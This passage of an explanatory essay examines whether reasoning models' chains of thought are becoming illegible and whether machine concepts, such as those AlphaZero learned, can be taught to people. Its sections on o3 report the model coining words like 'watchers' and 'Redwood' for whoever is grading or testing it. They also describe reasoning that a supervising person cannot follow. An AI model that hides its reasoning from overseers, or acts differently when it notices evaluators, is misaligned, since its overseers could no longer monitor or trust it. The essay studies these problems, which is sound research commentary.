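Here z is a chain of thought and y an answer, P is their probability in human writing, and π is their probability under the model. The sum grows whenever the model avoids something that people write. Suppose people reach the right answer 90 percent of the time, and a model copies their successful reasoning exactly but makes mistakes only 0.1 percent of the time. Its drift is 0.9 log(0.9/0.999) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.001), or about 0.37. If it makes one mistake in a million attempts, its drift is about 1.06. On this definition, drift grows without limit as the model's accuracy approaches 100 percent, even if every word it writes is clear English. The proof therefore doesn't show that better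 reasoning has to be less readable.

Sullivan and Koller also prove that outcome-based training allows a model's language to drift without limit, whereas supervised fine-tuning does not, though they note that outcome-based training doesn't necessarily cause drift. They worry that developers most need reinforcement learning for tasks that are new to their models. How serious this is depends on whether the largest models are more like Qwen, because they have learned so much in pretraining, or more like Llama, because developers keep giving them harder problems.

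### What developers have reason to prefer

Readable reasoning also has commercial advantages. DeepSeek kept its language reward even though it slightly reduced the model's performance because, according to *DeepSeek-R1*, people preferred more readable output. Engineers can find a model's mistakes more easily if they can follow its reasoning.

Users complain when even a model's finished text becomes idiosyncratic. Sullivan and Koller mention a program that translates "Claudish", the peculiar style of Anthropic's Claude models, into plain English. It turns "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" into "Only owners can merge". These complaints give companies a reason to fix the text customers see, but have less effect on reasoning that companies keep hidden.

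Companies also want reasoning to be cheap, but 1a3orn expects this pressure to favour English as long as strange reasoning is less efficient. If an unreadable style were much cheaper or more accurate, the same pressure would favour it.

### A good starting point

OpenAI's o3 is the hardest case for this view, because its repeated odd words don't look like anyone's notes. 1a3orn regards them as a product of faulty training, and expects better training to make reasoning clearer and more effective. In comments on the essay, another pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist, suggests that the demands of current tasks don't determine how a model writes, and that its style depends on the model's starting point for reinforcement learning and the details of the set-up.

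The calculation in the previous section showed that training has no tendency to replace one style with another that works equally well. A model that starts out writing clear English 99 percent of the time will therefore tend to continue, as will one that starts with a strange style. Developers can influence the starting point by choosing what a model imitates before reinforcement learning. If they use an earlier model's reasoning without filtering it, the new model may inherit its oddities, so strange text in several generations of one company's models could have a single cause.

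nostalgebraist points out that models from Google, xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and others write much more readable reasoning than o3, and that some of them are more capable. Schoen replies that their developers may have trained the reasoning text directly. Anthropic's models show why this is hard to settle. The company said it had stopped rewarding the wording of Claude's reasoning by Claude 4.5, but those models had first imitated reasoning from earlier ones. Anthropic also accidentally let the grader see the reasoning of several recent models.

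The good-starting-point hypothesis is hard to refute for much the same reason as Schoen's, since its defenders can attribute any strange text to a bad start. A fair test would apply the same reinforcement learning to two copies of a model, one trained to imitate clear reasoning and the other strange reasoning, for long enough to see whether the clear one stayed clear. DeepSeek's 7-billion-weight model comes closest to half of this test. It started from R1's edited reasoning but still drifted towards mixed languages when trained without the language reward. Mixing two human languages is a mild form of unreadability, and the model was small. Still, the result suggests that a good start may not be enough for long training runs unless training also rewards readable text.

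## The case that machine reasoning will be strange but teachable

AI systems may form concepts that people lack, and people may be able to learn many of them, much as Go professionals adopted some of KataGo's openings. This view concerns the concepts themselves, so it doesn't depend on whether models keep writing in English. The best evidence for it comes from AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's chess-playing successor, which produces no text.

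### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

If AlphaZero's knowledge had nothing in common with ours, a teacher would have nowhere to start. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for familiar chess concepts inside its network. They chose concepts that an ordinary program can calculate, such as whether a player still has both bishops. They then ran 100,000 positions from human games through the network and recorded its activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. For each concept and layer, they trained a probe, which is a simple weighted sum:

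g(z) = w · z + b

Here z is the list of activations, and training sets the weights w and the constant b to bring g as close as possible to the concept's true value. For yes-or-no concepts, the probe converts the sum into a probability. If the probe is also accurate on positions it wasn't trained on, the layer contains information about the concept in an easily readable form.

Researchers using probes found many human concepts in AlphaZero, although it had never seen a human game. They also used human concepts to predict AlphaZero's forecast of who would win. Early in training, the number and value of the pieces mattered most. King safety and piece mobility became important later. The relative values AlphaZero placed on the pieces approached the ones beginners learn from books.

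The overlap with human concepts is incomplete. A probe for threats on the board, as the conventional chess program Stockfish measures them, became more accurate during training and then less accurate as AlphaZero grew stronger. Most of the patterns the researchers extracted from the later layers remained unexplained. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found something similar in a different chess network of grandmaster strength. Human concepts could be detected with up to 85 percent accuracy in its early layers but only 50 to 65 percent in its deeper ones, which the paper describes as drifting towards alien representations. But the later layers may simply be choosing a move, a possibility that McGrath and colleagues raise about AlphaZero, and a network doing this may no longer need to represent the concepts found in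 its earlier layers.

Some of AlphaZero's preferences also seem to be accidents of training. In one well-known opening, two replies are about equally good, but one training run gave the first reply a probability of 93 percent and another gave it 6 percent. Someone who had learned one program's preferences might therefore have to learn different ones for the next.

### Finding concepts that people lack

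In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for chess knowledge that AlphaZero has and people lack. They first compared the network's activations on positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games. In one late layer, the activations for AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions and those for the grandmasters' games spanned 7,857, although the positions from AlphaZero's games were no more varied. This suggests that AlphaZero's games contain something that the grandmasters' games don't, but a direction is only a rough stand-in for an idea.

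The layer has 16,384 activations, so each position corresponds to a point in a space of 16,384 dimensions. Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a direction v in this space. They measure how strongly a position shows the concept with the product v · z, which multiplies each activation in z by the matching entry of v and adds up the results.

To find such directions, the researchers chose positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. Such positions probably turn on something that AlphaZero learned late. In each one, AlphaZero's search yields a preferred line of play and some inferior lines. The researchers solved this problem:

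minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every step t

Here zₜ⁺ is the activations t moves into the preferred line, and zₜ⁻ is the activations t moves into an inferior line. The norm ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. Minimising it makes most entries zero, so the concept involves few neurons.

Suppose a layer has only three neurons. The preferred line leads to activations of (2, 5, 1) and the inferior line to (2, 1, 4). The scores must differ by at least 1, because otherwise v could be all zeros. The smallest solution is v = (0, 0.25, 0), which gives the two lines scores of 1.25 and 0.25. The first neuron gets no weight because its activation is the same for both lines, and the second gets all the weight because its activations differ most. When the purpose of a plan is to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

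This procedure produces many directions, most of them useless. The researchers applied two filters:

- **Teachability.** For each direction, they collected other positions in which it separated good lines from bad ones. They then took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version's choice of move in fewer than 20 percent of these positions. They trained this student on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. Students improved more than others who had studied random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.
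- **Novelty.** They tried to rebuild each remaining direction from a fixed number of directions found in human games, and then from the same number found in AlphaZero's games. If the errors were 0.5 and 0.3, the novelty score would be 0.2. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error however many directions they used. This removed another 27.1 percent.

Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both. The novelty filter shows that a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than grandmasters' games, but not that the idea is new to people, since an idea they know but seldom use could also pass.

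### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then recruited four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each received a different set of three or four concepts and worked through three stages, with four puzzles per concept in each stage. In the first stage, the grandmasters tried to find the best continuation. In the second, they studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred lines. In the third, they tried to solve new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never named or explained a concept, and they counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

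| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The paper gives the fourth player's gain as 6 percentage points, which would fit 7 of 16 better than 7 of 15. Either way, the group's score rose from 25 percent to about 47 percent. The grandmasters did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same on 3 and worse on 2.

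In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The only difference was that Black's pawn had moved, slightly exposing the king. AlphaZero later gave up its queen for a bishop and a knight, which would have lost the game if the pawn had not moved. Each step makes sense once someone points it out. The grandmaster solved 0 of 4 puzzles before studying this concept and 2 of 4 afterwards.

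These results show that experts can get better at predicting a superhuman program's choices after seeing only a few examples. They are weaker evidence that the experts learned the particular concepts, because the grandmasters, unlike the AI students, had no comparison group that studied random positions. The grandmasters may have improved simply because they learned from the first puzzles to look for counterintuitive moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think players at this level already look for such moves. A second group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's lines from unrelated positions would have helped settle the question.

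The numbers are also small. The researchers report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, but this error looks too low. Eight gains, three ties and two losses, with a net gain of 11 puzzles, imply a standard error of at least 0.32 by the usual formula. Chance is still an unlikely explanation, but the result is less secure than the reported error suggests.

It is also unclear what the grandmasters could have told anyone else. Schut and colleagues admit they can't say exactly what two puzzles for the same concept have in common. They describe the concept only loosely, as using tactical threats to gain a long-term advantage. As in Go, a feel for such positions is enough to play better, but it would be less useful for explaining or justifying a machine's decision.

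Chess also makes teaching unusually easy. Grandmasters already use the same board, rules and goal as AlphaZero, and it can supply its preferred answer to any puzzle. A teacher trying to explain a model's new concept in law or biology might lack a supply of examples with reliable answers.

### New words for machine concepts

Grandmasters could learn from examples because they are exceptionally good at spotting patterns in chess. In most subjects, people need words to discuss a new idea. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining words for machine concepts. They accept that a long description in ordinary language might capture any given concept, but people would find it hard to discuss houseboats and courthouses if they had to describe a house every time they mentioned one.

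They also think a new word discourages the common mistake of assuming that a network's concept is the same as ours. Researchers at OpenAI once found a neuron that responded to whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the sentiment neuron, which invites that assumption. A label such as "sentiment-M", with M for machine, would remind readers that the two concepts probably differ in ways nobody has yet worked out.

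The method adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only the word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the network. The rest of the model stays fixed, so it behaves exactly as before when the word isn't used. To create a word for what a model rates as a good answer, the researchers had Gemma, a small Google model, write several answers to each question and score them. They then trained the word "good-M" so that asking for a good-M answer made the highest-scoring answers more likely and the lowest-scoring ones less likely.

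When the researchers asked Gemma for "extremely good-M" answers, it scored its own answers 3.8 out of 5 on average. When they asked for "extremely not good-M" answers, the average was 3.2. Gemma had not seen "good-M" with "not" in training, so the word had begun to combine with others as an ordinary adjective does. When asked for an extremely not good-M tiramisu recipe, Gemma refused, and refusals were often the answers it scored lowest. A person could learn from this that Gemma tends to give refusals low scores, although reading the scores would show the same thing.

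Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested seven words with simple meanings, such as "short", "flattering" and "wrong". They measured how far each word moved Gemma from its usual behaviour to the behaviour in the training examples:

gap closed = (score with the word − usual score) / (score of the training examples − usual score)

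The new words closed 92 percent of the gap on average. The researchers also asked Gemma what each word meant, had a stronger model summarise its replies, and replaced the word with the summary. The summaries closed 83 percent of the gap. This is encouraging because it means a model can sometimes put into plain English something it learned only from examples.

Single-word synonyms did much worse, and some were baffling. Gemma generated "lack" as a synonym for a word that meant "in one sentence". When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which closed about 65 percent of the gap to the training examples' average of 1.2 sentences. The word also worked on a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reducing its median answer from 37 sentences to 4. Such words, which Hewitt and colleagues call machine-only synonyms, show that an ordinary English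 word can affect models in a way that people wouldn't guess, even without the semantic drift that reinforcement learning might cause.

People had chosen nearly all of these concepts in advance. One concept, "more probable according to a stronger model", was not easy for them to define. Gemma produced such answers 67 percent of the time when it had a trained word for them, and 28 percent when it had only a few examples in its prompt. These figures measure how well Gemma learned the concept, not how well any person did. The experiments so far mostly show that people can use new words to control models. It is still mainly a hope that people can also come to understand words for truly unfamiliar concepts.

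The original method also let people use the new words but did not let the model write them. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) removes this restriction by training a second list of numbers, so the word can appear in text that the model learns to produce. The paper uses the words to control what a model learns in training, but a shared vocabulary would also require the model to be able to write them.

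### Models as teachers

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* that language models should actively teach people how the models work. They call this approach agentic interpretability. The model holds a long conversation with a user, estimates what the user already knows, and adapts its explanations. The researchers imagine a version of AlphaZero that could talk. It would detect that a player understood sacrifices but struggled with slow manoeuvres, introduce an idea called "super_chess_37", and set puzzles that the player could only just solve.

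The examples are hypothetical, but the proposal includes a test. After the lesson, the player would say whether the concept applied to new positions, and the researchers would compare those answers with the model's. If the researchers couldn't extract the model's answers, they could check whether the player's rating improved.

Models already explain their moves in English, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) predicts that this will speed up human learning. But an explanation can be clear but wrong, as when Claude said it had added two numbers by carrying the 1. Kim and colleagues concede that models often can't explain their own behavior accurately, and that learning from them through conversation works better with cooperative models than with deceptive ones. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that the results depend on how each conversation goes, so lessons would be hard to repeat or compare.

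*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed earlier experiments in which people made decisions with advice from AI. The person and the AI together tended to do better than either alone when people received both explanations and feedback on the results, but worse than the better of the two when they received explanations without feedback. The comparison is between different experiments, so it doesn't establish a cause, but it suggests that an AI teacher that explains its reasoning will help most in subjects like chess, where the learner can find out who was right.

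### Whether some reasoning could be beyond people

The chess experiment doesn't show whether every machine concept is teachable, because the researchers kept only concepts that a weaker program could learn. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that the answer will vary by subject. An advanced AI system may have little reason to replace our concept of a dog, since the features we use to recognise dogs may already be the best ones. But people keep replacing their concepts in physics and mathematics, and the essay predicts that AI systems will continue doing so past the point we have reached. Philosophers have asked whether some concepts could be permanently beyond human understanding.

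In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), Donald Davidson doubts that the idea of a wholly untranslatable way of thinking makes sense. Such thinking would have to be largely true to count as thought about the world, yet impossible to translate. Davidson argues that we can't separate truth from translation. We express what we know about truth in another language with sentences like "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white", which already contain a translation. He also argues that we can interpret a speaker only if we assume that most of their beliefs are true by our standards. Otherwise we could not tell a strange belief from an ordinary belief expressed in strange words.

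If Davidson is right, we could never have good reason to say both that a machine was reasoning and that none of its reasoning could be translated. But his argument allows large local gaps in what we can translate. We can interpret AlphaZero as trying to win and as judging one move better than another without knowing what it bases that judgment on. Language models learn from human text, so a total failure of translation is not the most likely problem with them.

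In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel replies to Davidson that some people can never grasp what others know. Someone whose mental development stopped at the age of nine could never understand Gödel's theorem or the general theory of relativity. Nagel imagines a world where everyone is like this. A philosopher there might argue, as Davidson does, that it makes no sense to speak of truths nobody could conceive, and would be wrong. We might likewise be unable to grasp what some more capable being knows.

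Nagel's example shows that the idea of reasoning people can't understand is coherent. It also shows that understanding can be one-sided, since we can follow a nine-year-old's thoughts better than the child can follow ours. An AI system that understood people perfectly might therefore still be unable to make itself understood. But the example gives no evidence that we are, or will be, in the child's position.

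Colin McGinn offers a reason to expect such limits in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). He calls a mind cognitively closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can't lead it to understand that theory. Monkeys can grasp things that rats can't, and people can grasp things that monkeys can't. It would be surprising if people could grasp everything, because human minds are also products of evolution. McGinn then argues that we can't form the concept that links consciousness to the brain, because we learn about consciousness through introspection and about the brain through perception, and neither can supply that concept.

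The general argument makes it plausible that human understanding has limits, but doesn't establish where they are. McGinn's specific argument depends on special features of consciousness, so it doesn't apply to a new idea in chess or algebra. The comparison with monkeys is also questionable because people, unlike monkeys, can write down an unfinished idea and pass it to the next generation. People have overcome many limits of memory and attention this way.

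David Deutsch builds on that difference in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argues that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be understood. Part of his argument is that any general-purpose computer can run any program, given enough time and memory. If thinking is a kind of computation, one thinker can surpass another only in speed and memory, and people can make up for both with better tools. For Deutsch, a truth we could never understand even with such help would be no different from magic.

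Deutsch's argument is weakest in the step from running a program to understanding it. AlphaZero's network performs roughly 1.5 billion multiplications to assess one position. A person who did one per second without stopping would finish in about 48 years, and would then know AlphaZero's assessment but not the reason for it. Deutsch could fairly answer that understanding means finding an explanation, not repeating the arithmetic. But some of a network's judgments may have no explanation much shorter than the arithmetic. His view that a good explanation always exists is a bold extrapolation from the success of science, and the universality of computers doesn't prove it.

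### Understanding with limited time

Even if Deutsch is right, that may not much help a person who has an hour to decide whether to act on a machine's advice. The grandmasters were among the top 0.004 percent of ranked players and had studied chess for most of their lives. After seeing four worked examples of each concept, they still missed more than half of the new puzzles. Someone who knew only the rules would presumably have learned almost nothing from the examples.

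New concepts also build on each other. If a model's argument uses 20 unfamiliar concepts and a specialist needs two hours to learn each, the specialist will need a full working week before starting on the argument itself. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* compares this to a modern physicist trying to explain electronics to people in the year 500. Those people could have learned the subject eventually, since their descendants did, but not in one conversation.

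People already divide the work of understanding difficult subjects. Few patients understand the chemistry of their medicines, but they can rely on someone who does. This could also work for machine concepts that come up often, because one person could spend months learning a concept and everyone else could rely on that person. It would work badly if a model formed a concept for a single problem and never used it again, or if models produced new concepts faster than specialists could learn them.

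## Whether strange reasoning text does any work, and whether it is growing

Strange text in a chain of thought may express an unfamiliar concept that a specialist could learn, but it may also be a useless habit or a sign that the model is breaking down. If the text helps models solve problems, further training for right answers should produce more of it. If it does nothing, developers can remove it with little loss in performance. If it comes from a fault, fixing the fault should make the reasoning both clearer and more accurate.

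### Three explanations and how to test them

Strange text is an efficient code if it leads to right answers more reliably or in fewer tokens than ordinary language would. Karpathy's prediction depends on such codes.

Strange reasoning text is vestigial if it contributes little or nothing to the answer but training has left it in place. Outcome-based training reinforces whole attempts, so a useless phrase that happened to appear in many early successes can become a habit. The phrase may survive as long as it doesn't cause mistakes or, under a length penalty, reduce the reward much.

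Strange reasoning text may come from a malfunction while the model is running, such as the model getting caught in a loop or the host's software running the network incorrectly. If so, we would expect the model's answers to get worse too.

Researchers can tell these explanations apart by interfering with the text. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 hard questions right in attempts that contain a strange passage. The researchers can change the passage and let the model finish, or discard the whole attempt and sample a new one. These invented results show what each explanation predicts:

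| What the researchers do | Efficient code | Vestigial text | Malfunction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the passage alone | 60 right | 60 right | 60 right |
| Remove the passage | 40 right | 60 right | 70 right |
| Paraphrase it in plain English | 60 right if the paraphrase keeps the meaning, but the text is longer | 60 right | About 70 right, since there is little meaning to keep |
| Sample a new attempt | Similar passages return, and about 60 are right | Similar passages return, and about 60 are right | The passages often disappear, and 75 are right |

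Removing any passage may confuse a model that was about to build on it, so researchers should also remove ordinary passages of the same length and compare the effects. Strange text might also help just by taking up space, because the network does another round of computation for every token, which it might use whatever the token is. Researchers could check this by replacing each token in the passage with a full stop. If accuracy stayed the same, the passage's content did not matter.

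Semantic drift doesn't fit neatly into the table, because a drifted word can be useful to the model without being an efficient code. In the earlier example of a model that writes "check" before trying another method, the word contributes to the reasoning, and removing it could cause mistakes. But "switch" would work equally well and use the same number of tokens.

### The same model on two hosts

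DeepSeek-R1 is the clearest example of the last test in the table. Its weights are public, so many companies run copies of it and sell access. The 14-model study described earlier, which found nonsense in R1's reasoning, tested R1 through a host called Targon. nostalgebraist, who had used R1 extensively and usually found its reasoning readable, reran the study's code with a different host, Novita.

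In both runs, R1 answered 100 graduate-level science questions three times each, without the multiple-choice options that normally come with them. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, then graded the legibility of the reasoning, with higher scores for less legible text. nostalgebraist had at first used a second host as well, but dropped it because its responses often lacked a final answer.

| | Targon | Novita |
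|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Samples scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partly correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Wrong answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

With Novita, the complete gibberish disappeared. No sample scored above 5, and nostalgebraist found none that was illegible in any meaningful sense. R1 also gave more correct answers and far fewer wrong ones.

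In the original run, 42 of the 60 samples that scored 7 or more ended in a wrong answer. The figures imply that only about a third of the others did. This difference could arise even if unclear writing does no harm, because R1 may write less clearly when a question is hard. To test this, nostalgebraist looked at the questions on which R1's three original samples had an average score of at least 7. R1 got these wrong 78 percent of the time with Targon and 48 percent of the time with Novita. Its overall error rate with Novita was 29 percent, so these questions were harder than the rest. But their difficulty can't explain why R1 did so much worse on them with Targon than with Novita.

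The most likely explanation is that Targon was running R1 incorrectly. It isn't clear what was wrong, because both hosts seem to have used R1 weights rounded to the same precision. DeepSeek no longer offers R1 through its own service, so there is also no official copy to compare them with. But Novita's better answers suggest that its copy was closer to the model DeepSeek trained.

The original study's author found the re-run convincing, accepted that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims, and said that it should have begun by testing which hosts were running the model properly. Other readers had also pointed out that the grader gave high illegibility scores to some text that was legible but hard to follow.

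The author's remaining objection was that strange reasoning might help a model reach the right answer, but less than clear reasoning would. Suppose R1 solved 20 percent of a set of questions with no written reasoning, 35 percent with strange reasoning and 50 percent with clear reasoning. The strange text would then be helping the model in a way that a person monitoring it could not follow. nostalgebraist agreed that this was possible. The re-run compared strange text with clear text, and did not test what would have happened if R1 had stopped writing when its text became strange. nostalgebraist suspects that the gibberish from Targon did nothing, but calls this a hunch.

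The author generated 100 answers to each of 100 questions to test whether legibility was related to accuracy. Overall, the two were barely correlated. Clearer reasoning went with higher accuracy on many individual questions and lower accuracy on many others, but some of these differences would appear by chance. If strange text were an efficient code, it ought to improve accuracy more consistently.

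The re-run covered only R1, so it doesn't show whether the random words the study found in R1-Zero's reasoning had a similar cause. The author thinks the results for Alibaba's Qwen models depend less on the host, but isn't confident. DeepSeek reported R1-Zero's language mixing from its own tests, so that finding doesn't depend on the study.

### The vocabulary of OpenAI's o3

A badly configured host probably doesn't explain o3's strange reasoning, because OpenAI was testing its own model. A 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research documented that o3's reasoning repeatedly uses certain words, including "overshadow", "disclaim", "illusions" and "marinade", in places where they don't seem to belong. OpenAI says the researchers compared how often each word appears in o3's reasoning with how often it appears in general web text, and looked for extreme outliers.

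"Overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as common in o3's reasoning as on the web. Even a word that appears only once in every ten million words of web text would, at 60,000 times that rate, appear six times in every thousand words. People's notes on science problems would be a fairer comparison than web pages, since anyone's rough working contains words that are rare in published prose, but such notes are very unlikely to use "overshadow" that often.

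The odd words were more common when o3 answered graduate-level science questions than when researchers tested its behaviour in invented scenarios, so they are not just a reaction to unusual tests. 1a3orn had suspected that outsiders were seeing the strangest one in a thousand of o3's chains of thought, but withdrew this after seeing how often the words appeared. 1a3orn also points out that the published examples may still be stranger than average. We can't tell from the frequencies whether the words are useful.

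Some of the vocabulary seems to have taken on new meanings. In a March 2026 post, OpenAI examined copies of the model saved at different points in reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Early on, the model rarely used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator". Later it used them more often, and more of those uses referred to something outside the scenario that was checking or grading its work. Researchers had to read extensively to find these words, because an ordinary word with a changed meaning is harder to notice than a misplaced "disclaim".

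The model also used "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI" in the five tests that the post examines. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had reported that GPT-5 sometimes wrongly attributed METR's tests to other organisations, such as Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI points out that this may not be a mistake, because the model seems to use "Redwood" for almost anything to do with AI safety or evaluation. If so, this is an ordinary change in meaning, like the British use of "hoover" for any vacuum cleaner. Readers can follow the text if they know the broader meaning. Otherwise, they may think the model is wrong about who is testing it.

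This is good evidence that o3's vocabulary changed during reinforcement learning, but weaker evidence that the words' meanings did. By the end of training, the model was also writing about grading and supervision more often. As grading becomes a more common subject, a word that can refer either to a grader or to something in the scenario will refer to a grader in a larger share of its uses. OpenAI found the same pattern for "reward", which people already use in this sense. "Aggregator" is harder to explain this way, because most people wouldn't use it for a grader.

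1a3orn thinks these changes fall far short of a new language. Schoen replies that nobody claims they are one, only that the meanings of words drift. Both can be right. A handful of words for graders isn't a language, but those words appear in the passages that a person supervising the model would most want to understand.

The repetitive loops seem to have a different origin. OpenAI's o3 sometimes writes strings such as "disclaim disclaim illusions". *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, which draws on the model's reasoning from before safety training, describes these strings as relatively infrequent at that stage compared with the finished model. Schoen, who was surprised by the finding, attributes most of the increase to safety training, in which OpenAI fine-tuned the model on examples that included chains of thought. Such fine-tuning usually makes a model's text more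 conventional, so it isn't obvious why it had the opposite effect here.

nostalgebraist cites a case in which an OpenAI model wrote the same 14-word phrase 14 times before moving on. An efficient code wouldn't contain such loops. They could in principle give the network time for useful computation, but nostalgebraist thinks they don't, and Schoen largely agrees.

Schoen and nostalgebraist disagree about the rest of o3's strange text. Schoen maintains that much of it is useful to the model, even though readers can't understand it. nostalgebraist doubts this, partly because OpenAI's models seem confused by the same words when someone includes them in a question. Critics of that test point out that models see a lot of accidental nonsense in users' messages and learn to ignore it. One critic repeated a version of the test that put the odd words in a request for a sudoku puzzle, and o3 took them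 as a hint that the puzzle should look "glitchy". A model may well treat a word differently in its own reasoning than in someone else's message.

A more informative test would remove or paraphrase the strange words in o3's reasoning and let the model continue. Ordinary users can't do this, because OpenAI doesn't let them edit the raw chain of thought. The available evidence points to at least two kinds of strange text in one model. Some of the vocabulary has probably drifted and may be useful, while the loops are probably vestigial or a malfunction.

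### Claude Mythos 5 and the card puzzle

In June 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. In the system card, its report on testing the model, Anthropic describes the chain of thought as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models. The difficulty usually comes from jargon or clipped phrases, but in rare cases a passage is almost completely illegible.

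Anthropic found the worst examples of illegible reasoning by having other Claude models summarise several hundred thousand transcripts from across the model's training, after which researchers read some of the summaries and transcripts. Illegible reasoning appeared in a few types of task when the model worked for a long time. It was most common and most extreme in one card puzzle near the end of training. In most of the attempts at this puzzle that involved long reasoning, the model began in normal language and became steadily less comprehensible. Illegible reasoning can therefore be rare overall but usual on a particular task.

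The published extract is full of card symbols, arrows, hyphens and skulls. The puzzle seems to be a form of patience in which the player arranges cards in columns and can set a few aside in temporary spaces, or cells. On that assumption, much of the notation makes sense:

| In the transcript | Probable meaning |
|---|---|
| K♣→t2 | Move the king of clubs to column 2 |
| 2♣→cell | Set the two of clubs aside in a cell |
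| t1-dig | Take cards off column 1 to reach one underneath |
| ⟸ | This depends on what follows |
| {6♠ 9♥}+1 | These two cards are in cells, and one cell is free |
| 9♥-drains-to-10♠ | The nine of hearts leaves its cell and goes onto the ten of spades |
| 💀 | This plan fails |

The numbers fit this reading. The model writes "+2" when one card is set aside, "+1" when two are, and "FULL" when three are, so there must be three cells. When a plan requires setting aside four cards at once, the model writes "FOUR" and four skulls.

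One part of the extract translates into ordinary English. With the six of spades, nine of hearts and four of clubs already in the cells, the model works through a plan to dig into column 6. The nine of diamonds and eight of spades can go onto the ten of clubs without using a cell. But the eight of hearts would need a cell, and none is free, so the plan fails. The model then turns to the option of digging into column 6 before column 2.

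In this text, the model keeps track of which cards are where, tests possible orders of play and rejects the ones that need too many cells. A person solving the puzzle might do the same on paper, so the text doesn't look like a malfunction. But without the layout of the cards, nobody can check whether the model's conclusions are right. The extract also uses labels such as "(ii)" and "(iv)" that the model must have defined earlier, so a reader would have to follow the whole attempt to understand them.

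Some of the notation could be a modestly efficient code. "2♣→cell" is shorter than the English sentence it replaces, and anyone who knows the puzzle can learn it quickly. But the text also contains rows of skulls, the German swear word "verdammt" and "AAAAAAAAAAAARGH". These don't seem to help with the puzzle, though repeated skulls might mark a dead end as especially important. They resemble a frustrated person's notes, which fits 1a3orn's view that models take their odd habits from human text. The gradual change within an attempt resembles how DeepSeek V3.2's sentences become more clipped as it reasons.

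To measure how much the notation helps the model, Anthropic could stop some attempts halfway, translate the text into full sentences and let the model continue. If the model solved the puzzle as often as before, the notation would only be saving space. If it did worse even after an accurate translation, the notation would be doing something that the interpretation above doesn't explain.

Anthropic also reports that the model typically returns to more normal language shortly before it replies to a person or makes a tool call, which is an instruction to another program, such as a command to run code. Training encourages this because a program will reject a garbled command, and the attempt may then fail, whereas strange private reasoning has no comparable consequence. The return to normal language shows that the model can still write clearly. It is weaker evidence that the strange passages are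 deliberate or useful, because the 14-model study also found that incoherent reasoning could precede coherent answers.

Anthropic separately tested whether the reasoning leaves out important steps. It gave several Claude models mathematics and physics problems with a limited number of known solution paths. For example, a physics problem might be solvable only by using the conservation of momentum. Anthropic assumed that a model used one of these paths if it got the answer right, and had a language model check whether the chain of thought mentioned that path. Mythos 5 mentioned known paths about as often as the other Claude models did, across several settings for how long to reason.

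This suggests that its denser style doesn't usually remove the main idea of a solution. But the test used competition mathematics and physics questions, and the most illegible text came from long attempts at a card puzzle. The judge may also recognise a theorem in shorthand that most people couldn't follow, so a model could pass the test with reasoning that is complete but not very legible.

### Whether strange text is becoming more common

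There is no single measure of strange text that researchers have applied to every major model, so the trend has to be pieced together from different comparisons:

| Models compared | What testers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-5.3-Codex | Share of reasoning tokens in non-Latin scripts | Rose from 0.016% to 0.55% |
| A version of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex | The same | Rose from 0.012% to 0.55% |
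| Mythos 5 and three earlier Claude models | A language model's score for illegible reasoning | Clearly higher in Mythos 5 |
| Mythos 5 and earlier Claude models | How often correct solutions mention a known path | About the same |

The first two rows come from Apollo Research tests reported in *GPT-5.3-Codex*, the system card for a 2026 model designed mainly for programming. The model used about 34 times as many non-Latin tokens as GPT-5. That is 55 per 10,000 tokens of chain of thought, up from fewer than 2.

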